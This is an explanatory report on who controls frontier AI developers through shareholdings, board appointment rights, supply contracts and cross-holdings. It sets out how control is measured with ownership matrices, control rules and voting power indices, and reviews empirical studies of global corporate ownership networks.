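# Mapping control over frontier AI through networks of ownership, shared directors and contracts

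## What does it mean to control a frontier AI company?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Only a few exist, and all of them depend on others. Investors hold their shares, outsiders sit on their boards, cloud providers (companies that rent out computing capacity, such as Amazon and Microsoft) run many of their models, chip makers supply and sometimes finance them, and governments regulate them and buy from them. Many of these relations appear in stock-exchange filings, corporate charters, court records or press releases. Researchers who map corporate control use these records to draw a network, with people and organisations as points and relations as lines, and work out from it who is in a position to decide what. Economists and sociologists developed these methods to study banks and industrial companies, decades before large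 language models existed.

### The developers in late 2026

In November 2026 the three highest-scoring models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a note from Artificial Analysis, which tests models on coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Which other companies count as frontier developers depends on the test. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put six laboratories above 50 points on the firm's index, including Meta, the Chinese company Moonshot and SpaceX's AI division. The firm then changed its mix of tests, and the scores spread out. In its October results (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the leading model scored 58, Google's best 50 and Moonshot's 46, while the best models whose weights anyone could then download, from the Chinese companies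 DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. A map of control over frontier AI therefore clearly includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but which others belong on it is debatable. Some developers, such as those at Google, Meta and SpaceX, are also divisions of larger companies, so who controls them depends on who controls the parent.

Whoever controls these companies decides who gets the models and when. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to all paying ChatGPT users (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic instead kept the full version of Mythos 5 from the public because of the model's capability and sold a restricted version, according to 哈佛商业评论's *国内谁最可能对标Anthropic* (2026), an article from the Chinese edition of *Harvard Business Review*. Somebody in or around each company had the power to choose otherwise. Customers mostly lack that power.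 Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that neither a subscription nor a purchase of public shares gives customers much say over the rules that Anthropic's models follow.

### Control over which decision?

Control is the ability to decide, or to block, what a company does on a stated matter. The matter has to be stated because a party may control some decisions and not others. One party may be able to stop a merger but have no say over a product launch, and another may be able to fire the chief executive but not sell the company.

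US law on foreign investment defines control unusually concretely. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* describes it as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses that power. Such matters include mergers, the sale of the main assets, the closure or relocation of research facilities, major spending, new lines of business, significant contracts, the handling of confidential technical information, and the hiring and firing of senior managers or of staff with access to sensitive technology. Nearly all of these decisions would matter at an AI laboratory.

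The worked examples in the same rule show that ownership percentages are a poor guide to control. An investor with 7% of the voting shares and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts controls the company, but an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard protections does not. In a partnership, a general partner with a 2% interest and sole authority over all important matters has control, while two limited partners with 49% each do not. If the limited partners also have a veto over major investments and the right to choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards, all three partners have control.

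Unlike the definition above, the rule does not count some blocking rights, such as a veto over the sale of substantially all the assets, as control on their own. That makes sense for a regulator who must give a yes-or-no answer on whether someone controls a whole company. Someone mapping who makes which decisions should still record the veto, but only as control over a sale.

Other branches of US law mix judgement with thresholds. The federal securities rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines control as the power to direct management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, finds that the states have generally followed this functional approach, with some adding presumptions at set levels of voting power. Banking law combines fixed thresholds, including 25% of any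 class of voting shares, with a looser test of "controlling influence". Under that test, the Federal Reserve presumes control from combinations of voting shares, governance rights, business relationships and total equity, according to a legal note on JD Supra. A threshold has the great advantage that two analysts with the same shareholder list will reach the same answer, but it misclassifies cases like the 7% and the 13% investor. Such cases are common among AI companies because of their special shares and very large supply contracts.

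### Four sources of control

Votes are the most familiar source of control. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document, but they do not ordinarily vote on whether to release a model.

The right to appoint directors can be separate from ordinary voting rights, because a company's charter may reserve board seats for a particular holder. For instance, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, before Anthropic listed its shares, a trust with a single share could elect four of the company's seven directors. This right gives only indirect control, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and may not act as the holder wants. The holder's remedy is to replace them.

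Contract terms can give strong control over a company, but only on the narrower matters they cover. For example, a company may need its lender's consent to take on new debt, or a partner may hold exclusive rights to sell one of its products in some market.

The fourth source is the ability to withdraw money or computing capacity. A cloud provider with no vote or board seat can decline to renew a contract, and an investor can stay out of the next funding round. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) argues that dependence on scarce inputs creates power, but a supply contract alone does not show how much power the supplier has. That depends on whether the laboratory could find the same capacity elsewhere in time and whether the supplier could do without the customer. Public documents seldom settle either point, so this source is the hardest of the four to measure.

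### Shares and public benefit corporations

An ordinary share carries both economic rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if somebody buys the company, and voting rights, which are a say in electing directors and approving major decisions. A charter can separate these rights by creating classes of shares that carry, for example, ten votes, one vote or no votes per share. Investors accept shares with fewer or no votes because they want the returns, and founders keep the shares with more votes so that they can raise money without losing control of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock at Anthropic, with only one for sale. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, described a single special share through which seven people hold 50.1% of the company's voting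 power.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, has allowed the form since 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen such companies that are publicly traded or plan to be. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

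Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests. The stated public benefit does not give directors a duty to the public. Shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is 0.0002% of the stock, so a plaintiff would be easy to find. Winning would be harder, because a director satisfies the balancing duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve.

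A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026. The case concerned a financing that would raise a group of investors' share of a company's stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge held that the directors' duty could not simply be to get shareholders the best value, and dismissed the claims (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

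Public benefit status therefore widens what directors may do but does not change who picks them. If anything, it makes appointment rights more valuable, because directors have more room for judgement. Cooley (2026) notes that since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority of shareholders to adopt or drop the status, so a board and an ordinary majority of shareholders can drop it unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

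### Nodes, ties and layers

To compare many such arrangements, researchers represent them as a network, in which the actors are nodes and the documented relations between them are ties. Mathematically, the network is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of ties, and a pair (u, v) in E is a tie that runs from u to v. Some ties run one way, such as an investor's ownership of part of a laboratory. Partnerships run both ways, so both (u, v) and (v, u) belong to E. A tie can also have a weight, such as a percentage of shares or a sum in dollars, and it needs a date, because stakes change hands and contracts expire.

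Ties between companies sometimes form a cycle. If company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A, none of the three is at the top. Cen and colleagues note that some cycles are signs of a healthy industry, while others may indicate circular financing, in which money returns to its source and inflates apparent value. Their map starts from 36 model developers and includes only organisations, which suits a study of supply. A map of control also needs to include founders, trustees and directors, since individuals hold many of the decisive rights.

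Each layer contains ties of one kind, and the same two companies can be tied in several layers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a chip designer, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Drawing these ties as a single thick line would hide that they are a sale, a possible loan and a shareholding, each with its own terms. The layers also have no common unit, because there is no fixed rate for converting between a tenth of the votes, a board seat and a billion dollars of equipment.

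### An invented laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 shares. A supplier owns 300 non-voting shares, the founder owns 50 shares with 20 votes each, and other investors own the remaining 650 with one vote each. The founder thus holds 5% of the economic rights but 61% of the votes (1,000 of 1,650). A trust with no claim on the profits appoints four of the seven directors, and the shareholders elect the other three. The supplier also provides 80% of the laboratory's computing capacity under a contract that ends next year.

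| Layer | Leading party | What follows from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic rights | Supplier, with 30% | The largest single share of profits or sale proceeds |
| Voting rights | Founder, with 61% | Election of three directors; a veto over charter changes |
| Appointment rights | Trust, with four of seven seats | A board majority that can replace the chief executive or hold back a model |
| Supply contract | Supplier, with 80% of capacity | Possible power to stop the next large training run |

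A merger would need approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors could refuse to propose one and the founder could vote one down, so a merger would require both to agree. The supplier's power over the training run comes from the contract, so the supplier would keep it even after selling all its shares.

Suppose an analyst averages the four layers to get one score per party. The supplier has 30% of the economic rights, no votes, no directors and 80% of the computing capacity, so it averages 27.5%. The founder, credited with the three elected seats, averages 27.1%. The trust ranks last at 14.3%, even though its appointees have the final say on whether a model is released.

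### Three questions that people often merge

How concentrated an industry is depends on how one measures the size of its companies. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The gap between the American leaders and their Chinese rivals is much narrower in test scores, at least for Moonshot.

Market share doesn't show who controls a company. The evidence for that is in charters, shareholder lists and contracts. Three companies that divide a whole market could each be controlled by different people, and a hundred firms with tiny market shares could all belong to one parent.

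Showing that several parties act together requires yet another kind of evidence. In two examples from the foreign-investment rule, as published in eCFR, an American investor holds half of a company's votes and five unrelated foreign investors hold a tenth each. The five control the company if they financed their purchase jointly, vote as a block and have an informal arrangement to do so, but not if they have no such arrangement. A list of shareholders would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a shared investor or supplier is a reason to look for coordination between rival AI developers, but only an agreement, a record of communication or conduct that is hard to explain otherwise would be evidence of it.

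## How is control calculated from shareholdings?

A shareholder list covers a single company, and many of the shareholders on it are companies with shareholders of their own. To trace ownership through these companies, researchers combine many lists into one table, the ownership matrix W. Its entry W_ij is the fraction of company j that shareholder i holds directly. For instance, if a fund holds 45% of a laboratory, the entry in the fund's row and the laboratory's column is 0.45. Each column adds up to 1, or less if the smallest shareholders are missing from the data.

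### From direct to indirect stakes

If i holds 60% of k and k holds 30% of j, then i has an indirect stake of 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% in j. Adding up such products over every possible intermediary k gives Σ_k W_ik W_kj, which is how mathematicians define the entries of the matrix product W². In the same way, W³ contains the stakes that run through two intermediaries, and so on. The total of direct and indirect stakes is

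S = W + W² + W³ + …

There is no need to add the terms one by one. Multiplying S by W gives W² + W³ + …, which is S without its first term, so SW = S − W. Rearranging gives S(I − W) = W, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and therefore

S = W(I − W)⁻¹.

The sum converges if the largest eigenvalue of W, which measures how fast repeated multiplication makes the entries grow or shrink, is below 1 in absolute value. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) gives a simpler sufficient condition, which is that every group of companies that own one another must include at least one with a shareholder outside the group. If A owned all of B and B owned all of A, each pass around the loop would add the full stake again and the sum would grow forever. Real groups have an outside owner, so the sum rarely fails to converge.

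### Five companies with a cross-holding

Take a holding company H, two operating companies A and B, a fund F and an AI laboratory L. A and B own shares in each other, which is called a cross-holding.

| Shareholder | Stake in A | Stake in B | Stake in L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 80% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| Small shareholders | 15% | 20% | 0 |

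H's stake in A starts at the 60% it holds directly. Each trip round the loop from A to B and back adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the previous amount, so the total is 60% + 12% + 2.4% + … = 60% / (1 − 0.2) = 75%. H's stake in B is 80% of its 75% stake in A, or 60%. H's stake in L is 30% of 75% plus 25% of 60%, or 37.5%.

H ends up with 75% of A, although it bought only 60%, because B owns a quarter of A and A owns most of B. Counting only shareholders other than A and B themselves, H has a claim to 75% of A, A's small shareholders to 18.75% and B's small shareholders to 6.25%, which adds up to 100%. If L pays out $100 million and every company passes on all it receives, F gets $45 million, H gets $37.5 million and the small shareholders share the remaining $17.5 million.

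### Double counting and its corrections

The same formula gives wrong results for the companies inside the loop. It shows A owning 25% of itself, 100% of B and 62.5% of L. A actually owns 80% of B and 50% of L (30% directly and 20% through B). If A, B and L are each worth $100 million on their own, the formula values A's stakes at $187.5 million instead of $130 million, because it counts the stakes again each time the chain of ownership passes through A.

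The remedy is to stop following a chain once it returns to its starting point. Baldone, Brioschi and Paleari proposed this in 1998, and Vitali and colleagues write the corrected stakes as

Ŝ_ij = W_ij + Σ_k≠i Ŝ_ik W_kj.

They also prove that deleting every tie that points to A before calculating what A holds gives the same result. In their example of six companies, each worth one unit, the plain formula put one company's value at 55 units, and the correction reduced it to 4.7.

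Vitali and colleagues also found a distortion that this correction does not remove. Suppose an investor owns 1% of company X, company Y owns the other 99%, and X owns all of Y. The formula gives the investor 1% / (1 − 0.99) = 100% of X. This is correct for dividends, since nobody else outside the loop can receive them, but it greatly overstates the investor's control, because whoever manages X and Y can vote the other 99%. Their algorithm first calculates the values inside the loop, then gives outside shareholders only their direct fraction of those values. In the six-company example, this cut the outside shareholder's value from 6 units to 1.5.

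Another approach discounts stakes held through long chains. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods, describes an algorithm that replaces the formula for S with W(I − αW)⁻¹, where α lies between 0 and 1. Each additional step in a chain multiplies the stake by α. With α = 0.5, H's stake in A falls from 75% to 63%, because the loop adds less to it. But H's stake in B falls from 60% to 25%, even though H has a majority of A and A has a majority of B. The choice of α is also arbitrary, so I would not rely much on a ranking that depends on it.

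Some cross-holdings leave a company with no identifiable outside controller. In *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004) traced the owners of large German companies as of 1991. They found that the insurer Allianz was the largest shareholder of both its own largest shareholder and one of its joint second-largest shareholders. Allianz appeared to control itself, and they classified it as widely held.

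### Rules for turning stakes into control

*COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) interprets the matrix S as a cumulative flow of dividends and treats control as a separate calculation. To calculate control, researchers need a rule that turns each stake in W into a degree of control C_ij.

Under the simplest rule, the majority threshold, C_ij = 1 if W_ij is above 50%, and every other shareholder of j then gets 0. In the example, H controls A, and A controls B, so H also controls B. No single shareholder has a majority of L, but A and B together hold 55% of it, and H can direct how both vote. If the analyst pools these stakes, H controls L with a claim to only 37.5% of its profits. Some published versions of the rule don't pool stakes, and under those versions nobody controls L.

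Many studies set the threshold lower, at 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%, because large listed companies rarely have a majority shareholder. But at 20%, A, B and F would all count as controllers of L, so the analyst needs another rule to choose among them.

Under the proportional rule, C_ij = W_ij, so a 30% stake gives 30% of the control. F then has 45% of the control over the laboratory, and H has 37.5%. This rule needs no threshold and leaves minority shareholders with some influence, but it gives A's small shareholders 15% of the direct control over A even though H can always outvote them.

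The relative rule, which Glattfelder and Battiston (2009) used in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations*, compares each stake with the others:

C_ij = W_ij² / Σ_l W_lj².

Squaring favours a shareholder that is much larger than the rest, even if its stake is small in absolute terms. In L, the squares of 30, 25 and 45 are 900, 625 and 2,025, so A gets 25% of the control, B 18% and F 57%. The squared stakes of A's and B's many small shareholders are negligible, so H is the only outsider with any control over either company. H therefore gets both companies' control of L, 43% in all.

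The weakest-link rule applies to a whole chain and sets control equal to the smallest stake in it:

control along a chain from i to j = min(W_ik, W_kl, …, W_mj).

A shareholder with 40% of one company, which has 20% of another, gets 20% control over the second company (the smallest stake in the chain) but only 8% of its profits (the product of the stakes). In the example, H's chain through A alone gives it min(60%, 30%) = 30% control over L, and its chain through A and B gives it min(60%, 80%, 25%) = 25%. There is no agreed way to combine the two figures.

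| Rule applied to L | H | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, without pooling | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, with pooling | 100% | 0 |
| Proportional | 37.5% | 45% |
| Relative | 43% | 57% |
| Weakest link, strongest chain only | 30% | 45% |
| Weakest link, both chains added | 55% | 45% |

I think the pooled majority correctly identifies who controls an ordinary shareholder vote at L, provided that H decides how A and B vote. The proportional rule is a better guide to who gains from L's profits, but it would predict the wrong winner of the vote.

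The weakest link is the most sharply criticized of these rules. Edwards and Weichenrieder, who trace its use to a 1999 study by La Porta and colleagues, object that no theory supports it. In their example, one owner holds 26% of a company, another holds 90% of a different company, and each company holds 25% of a third firm. The rule gives both owners 25% control over the third firm, though the 90% owner can direct their company's votes and the 26% owner may not be able to.

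Linotype-Hell, a German firm, is a real example. Siemens held 33.33% of it, and the Siemens family held 10% of the votes in Siemens. Another firm, Frega, held 16.67% of Linotype-Hell, and Commerzbank held 40% of Frega. La Porta and colleagues applied the weakest-link rule by following the largest direct shareholder, which makes the Siemens family the controller with 10%. But under the same rule, Commerzbank has a larger share, 16.67%, through Frega.

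### Voting power indices

All of these rules except the majority threshold assign more control to a larger stake, but a larger stake does not always carry more power in a vote. A voting power index instead counts how often a shareholder's votes decide the result.

Suppose three shareholders hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and decisions need more than half. A majority takes at least two of them. The Shapley-Shubik index considers every order in which the shareholders could join a coalition, and counts how often each one is pivotal, meaning that their votes take the total past 50%. There are six possible orders, and the second shareholder to join is always pivotal. Each shareholder comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

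The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order. For each shareholder, there are four possible sets of supporters among the other two: neither, one, the other, or both. The shareholder's votes change the result only when exactly one of the others is in favour, which is two of the four cases. The raw index is therefore 1/2 for each shareholder. Dividing by the total of 3/2 again gives one third each, so the holder of 25% has as much power as the holder of 40%.

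In general, for a company with n shareholders,

Shapley-Shubik index of i = Σ m!(n − m − 1)! / n!

raw Banzhaf index of i = (number of groups that i's votes turn from losing to winning) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where the sum runs over the same groups that i's votes turn from losing to winning, and m is the number of members in the group before i joins. Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2018), in *Global Ownership and Hierarchies of Firms*, give the extreme case of stakes of 49%, 2% and 49%, where the holder of 2% is again equal to the others.

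The results depend on how the remaining shares are spread. Edwards and Weichenrieder calculate that a 45% holder facing 55 holders of 1% each has about 80% of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index and practically 100% by Banzhaf. If one holder has a fraction x of the votes, with x below 1/2, and a vast number of tiny holders have the rest, the large holder's Shapley-Shubik index is x/(1 − x). This is because the large holder is equally likely to join the coalition at any point, and it is pivotal if the tiny holders who joined before it have between 1/2 − x and 1/2 of all votes. That range is x wide, out of the 1 − x that the tiny holders have in total.

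In the same situation the Banzhaf index is 100%, however small x is, because the tiny holders vote independently and split almost exactly evenly, so the large holder decides every vote. A 5% holder would have all of the power by the Banzhaf index but 5.3% by the other index. If the other 95% instead belongs to 190 holders with 0.5% each, the rescaled Banzhaf index drops to about 6%. This sensitivity to how the smallest holdings are distributed is a serious weakness, since researchers rarely know that distribution.

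Power indices also depend on when the analyst pools the stakes. In L, with holders of 30%, 25% and 45%, each direct shareholder has one third of the power. Adding A's and B's power together gives H two thirds. But if the analyst first combines their stakes into one block of 55%, H has all the power and F has none. Pooling first makes more sense here, because A and B will not vote against each other if H directs both.

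### Turnout, blocs and other assumptions

Both indices assume that shareholders act independently and, in their usual form, that everybody votes. Changing these assumptions can overturn the result. If the 25% holder in the three-way example doesn't vote, the 40% holder has 40/75 = 53% of the votes cast and decides every vote. If a fraction t of all votes is cast, a stake above t/2 is a majority of the votes cast, so at 60% turnout a stake above 30% is enough.

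If the holders of 35% and 25% agree to vote together, their bloc has 60% and the largest shareholder has no power. A shareholder list does not record such agreements. It also does not record lasting hostility between two holders, which would make some coalitions much less likely than they are in the formulas.

Power also depends on the majority required. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, the holders of 40% and 35% can still pass it together, but neither can pass it with only the 25% holder. The two larger holders then have half the power each, and the smallest has none. A power index must therefore be calculated separately for each kind of decision, since a shareholder with no power over charter changes can still be decisive in ordinary votes.

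Abeltino and colleagues add that the classical indices describe a single isolated vote, so they cannot by themselves measure control among companies that own one another. Analysts have to trace the ownership first, or repeat the vote at every level of the chain.

### Unequal votes and separate classes of director

All the calculations so far assume one vote per share. Where that is false, the analyst should keep W for money and build a second matrix, U, for votes:

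U_ij = votes that i can cast in company j / all votes in company j.

The votes that i holds are its shares in each class multiplied by the votes per share in that class, summed over all classes. In the invented laboratory with a supplier, a founder and a trust, the supplier has 0.30 in W and 0 in U, while the founder has 0.05 in W and 0.61 in U. The control rules and power indices then apply to U.

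*Economic relativity* (2025) uses a separate control matrix in this way and adjusts it for shareholder agreements and legal limits on influence. U should also account for voting caps and for rules that stop a subsidiary from voting shares in its parent. If such a rule applied to B in the five-company example, H's 60% stake in A would carry 60/75 = 80% of the votes.

Most global studies use the Orbis database. According to Vitali and colleagues, its recorded percentages refer to voting shares where that information is available. A matrix built from Orbis may therefore mix voting shares in some companies with plain shareholdings in others.

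The calculation needs another step when different shares elect different directors. For each class of seats, the analyst makes a vote matrix that includes only the shares entitled to elect those directors, and works out who controls that election. The analyst then treats the board as a second vote, in which each party's weight is the number of seats it fills. In the invented laboratory, the trust fills a majority of the seats, so it has an index of 1 for ordinary board decisions and the founder has 0. For a merger, which both must approve, each has an index of one half. These figures are upper limits, since the right to choose directors gives only indirect control. Anthropic needs both adjustments because it has several classes of stock and special shares.

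### How the rules compare on real data

Edwards and Weichenrieder compared the measures on 97 of the largest listed companies in Germany, allowing for non-voting shares, multiple votes and voting caps. The largest direct shareholder had on average 47% of the control by counting votes, 65% by the Shapley-Shubik index and 82% by the Banzhaf index. That shareholder had complete control of 7 companies by counting votes, 46 by Shapley-Shubik and 75 by Banzhaf. The choice of measure mattered much more in this sample than tracing the chains up to the ultimate owners, which hardly changed the averages, although in 27 companies the largest direct shareholder was itself a company with large owners.

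To find the best measure, an earlier version of *Control Rights, Pyramids, and the Measurement of Ownership Concentration* (2009) tested how well each one explained share prices. In theory, a company should be worth less, relative to its book value, if its largest owner has more control, because that owner can divert profits from the other shareholders. The Banzhaf index performed worse in this test than vote counts or the Shapley-Shubik index. In the 2009 version, which used more data, the weakest-link rule also performed poorly. The test is indirect, since a measure could fail it because the theory about share prices is wrong.

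Evidence from other voting bodies favours the Banzhaf index. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), on the International Monetary Fund, cites work by Leech showing that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the largest member's influence when there are a few large holders and many small ones. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) notes that no such model has become standard in corporate finance, and uses both raw shares and Shapley-Shubik weights in its own analysis. Reporting at least two measures therefore seems wise.

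Applied to global data, the rules can give very different results for the same company. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) ranks the shareholders of 49 million companies in 2016 by the revenue of the companies they could control. The asset manager BlackRock came 1st by the Shapley-Shubik index applied to direct stakes, 882nd by chains of majority holdings, and 31,340th by the paper's own network power index.

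That index comes from a simulation. In each round, the shareholders of every company join a coalition in random order, and the shareholder whose votes take the coalition past half of the total controls the company for that round. In the next round, the controller also casts the votes that the company holds in other companies. A shareholder's index for a company is the fraction of rounds in which it controls that company. To keep ownership loops from locking in a false controller, the program occasionally resets a company at random.

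Mizuno and colleagues illustrate the effect of pooling with a company whose shareholders A, B and C hold 40%, 30% and 30%. B also owns half of C, and an outsider owns the other half. In half of the cases, B controls C's block as well as its own and therefore has a majority. In the other half, different holders control the three blocks, and B has a one-in-three chance of casting the deciding vote. B's power is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3, while A's is 1/6.

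BlackRock ranks low when control is traced through chains of majority stakes, because it seldom owns more than half of a company. It ranks even lower on the network index, which assigns its power to its own shareholders, such as the bank PNC, which then held 21%. Assigning power this way makes sense only if those shareholders can tell BlackRock how to vote, and Mizuno and colleagues stress that they measure potential power, not its use. The Chinese government, which owns companies outright through state bodies, ranked first by both methods. Totals for the whole economy may depend less on the choice of rule, because Vitali and colleagues got similar global results with the majority, proportional and relative rules.

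Rungi and colleagues applied the majority rule most broadly, using ownership records for 53.5 million companies in 2015. About 10.3 million of these had an ownership tie to another company. Their program first looks for a majority shareholder among each company's direct shareholders. It then checks whether that shareholder is itself majority-owned, and pools the stakes of all companies under the same parent. It repeats these steps up the chain until nothing changes. Where no majority emerges, it computes the raw Banzhaf index and treats a shareholder with an index above 0.5 as dominant.

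This produced about 2.4 million parent companies with 4.7 million subsidiaries. Three quarters of the groups consisted of one parent and one subsidiary. Only about 2,000 parents, or 0.08%, had more than 100 subsidiaries, but their groups accounted for more than half of all recorded sales. More than half of the subsidiaries had no sales figures. Depending on how these gaps were treated, the fraction of parents whose groups accounted for half of sales ranged from 0.08% to 1%.

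Tracing chains of ownership mattered more here than in the German sample, at least across borders. Parents controlled 85% of their domestic subsidiaries directly but only 46% of their foreign ones. About 2,100 companies were more than ten steps from their parent, and one British car-park operator was twenty steps away, through a chain that passed through Luxembourg and back to Britain. Almost a quarter of foreign subsidiaries were directly owned by a company in their own country, so a list of direct shareholders would not have shown the foreign parent.

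The method also handled cross-holdings poorly. The Toyota group had eight parent companies at the top, linked by minority stakes in one another, whereas Microsoft appeared as a single parent with 389 subsidiaries.

The dominant minority stakes are the least certain part of the count. Under the formula that Rungi and colleagues use, a 5% holder facing 190 holders of 0.5% each has a raw Banzhaf index of about 0.53, just enough to count as dominant. They also left out control through contracts and through shares with extra votes. They note that including such shares would only require rescaling the votes, but including contracts would require a numerical value for control that can't be derived from shareholdings.

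## What have studies of corporate ownership found?

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) is the best-known attempt to compute control across the world economy. It traced the owners and subsidiaries of 43,060 transnational corporations. Its most quoted result, that 147 firms hold nearly 40% of the control, is easy to misread. Later studies followed the network through the financial crisis, examined index fund managers, and investigated whether companies with the same shareholders compete less.

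### From 43,060 corporations to a bow-tie

Vitali and colleagues started with the 2007 edition of the Orbis database, which listed about 37 million people and firms. They counted a company as transnational if it held at least 10% of the shares of companies in more than one country. Many subsidiaries of large groups also met this definition, so when a subsidiary's ultimate owner was a listed company, they kept only the owner. They kept Coca-Cola, for example, and left out its Greek and Austrian bottlers. This left 43,060 corporations. They then used a search program to trace every chain of ownership down from these corporations to the companies they owned, and up to their shareholders. The resulting network had 600,508 nodes and 1,006,987 ownership ties.

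The network consists of 23,825 separate pieces, most of them tiny. The largest piece has 463,006 nodes. It contains only 36% of the 43,060 transnational corporations, but those earn 94% of the revenue of the whole set. Its core is a group of 1,318 companies, each of which owns a stake, directly or through other companies, in every other. The core and the nodes around it form a shape that network researchers call a bow-tie.

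| Part of the network | Nodes | Relation to the core | Share of the corporations' revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-section | 5,616 | Owns shares in the core, which owns none in return | 2.2% |
| Core | 1,318 | Members own one another, directly or through others | 18.7% |
| Out-section | 324,561 | The core owns shares in it, and it owns none in return | 59.9% |
| Tubes and tendrils | 131,511 | Side branches that bypass the core | 13.5% |
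| Separate pieces | 137,502 | No link to the largest piece | 5.8% |

On average, each core company has ties to about 20 others in the core, and core companies hold about three quarters of the ownership of the core. Three quarters of core companies are financial firms.

Vitali and colleagues did not test whether chance alone would produce such a core. The usual test is to compare the real network with a null model, which is a randomised network. They did not run one, partly because of the computation required and partly because shuffling the ties would create impossible portfolios. An investor who can afford 10% of a small company cannot necessarily afford 10% of a giant. This is a fair reason, but without a null model the study only describes the bow-tie and does not show that it is unusual.

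### What the 40% is a share of

To measure control, Vitali and colleagues gave each transnational corporation a value equal to its operating revenue. They then added up the revenue of all the corporations each shareholder controlled, directly or through other companies, and called the sum the shareholder's network control. Their main rule for deciding who controlled a corporation was the majority threshold. Network control can differ greatly from size. Walmart was near the top by revenue, but its network control was zero because it held no shares in other transnational corporations.

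Just 737 holders, or 0.61% of the corporations and shareholders in the ranking, held 80% of all network control. Of these, 298 were transnational corporations, 147 of which belonged to the core. Those 147 together held 38.37% of all network control, which headlines reported as "nearly 40%".

The figure is therefore a share of the computed control over transnational corporations' revenue, summed over all holders. It is not a share of the world's companies, wealth or output. Nor is it a share of the corporations' revenue, because the total counts some revenue more than once. If a fund controls a holding company that controls a car maker, the car maker's revenue counts towards both the fund's score and the holding company's. Even Faust's critical paper *Global Corporate Control* (2014) describes the result as potential control of about 40% of the corporations themselves.

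The number 147 also depends on the 80% cut-off for a top holder and on the control rule. The proportional rule gives 151 firms with 39.5% of the control, and the relative rule gives 122 firms with 37.3%. The 147 are not the smallest group with that much control, since the top 50 holders, several of them outside the core, together had 39.8%.

### Whose shares are they?

Barclays ranked first, with 4% of all network control, followed by the American fund managers Capital Group and Fidelity. Faust objects that most of the shares behind Barclays' ranking belonged to clients of its fund management arm, such as pension funds and private savers. In such arrangements, a separate bank typically keeps the assets, the clients receive the gains, and the parent bank earns only fees. If the parent bank failed, the clients would still own their shares.

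Faust argues that crediting these holdings to the parent banks made the study show a banking centre that doesn't exist. Independent fund managers are linked to the banks only because most funds follow stock indices that include large banks. He also suspects double counting, since State Street, ranked fifth, largely keeps and votes shares for other companies' funds, and Capital Group appears twice in the top 50.

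Two of the study's three authors, Glattfelder and Battiston, reply that Orbis's preference for voting shares avoids the problem of custodians and clients. This answer works well for fund managers, who usually vote their clients' shares, but poorly for their parent banks, because nothing in the data shows that a bank tells its fund arm how to vote. Faust's research found that fund managers tend to coordinate votes centrally, but it found no sign of a common will across all the funds of one bank or insurer. The defensible choice is to assign the votes to the fund manager rather than to its parent company.

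Another objection is that many institutional investors don't use their power. Vitali and colleagues respond that they measure what holders could influence, and that investors can press management in private. They cite studies in which Fidelity's funds voted against management on governance proposals 33% of the time, while eleven other cases averaged more than 60%. They add that only 49 of the 737 top holders were mutual funds, but this count is weak evidence because it relies on an industry code that Barclays, Capital Group and Fidelity do not have.

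The law also affects how much control a stake gives its holder. German companies have supervisory boards that include employee representatives and must serve the company's interest. Faust also notes that dispersed shareholders held more than half of the shares in only about a fifth of Germany's 100 largest companies. Faust is asking what shares let a buyer do. Vitali and colleagues cite earlier research on who buys shares, which found that investor protection was the only national factor that significantly affected ownership patterns.

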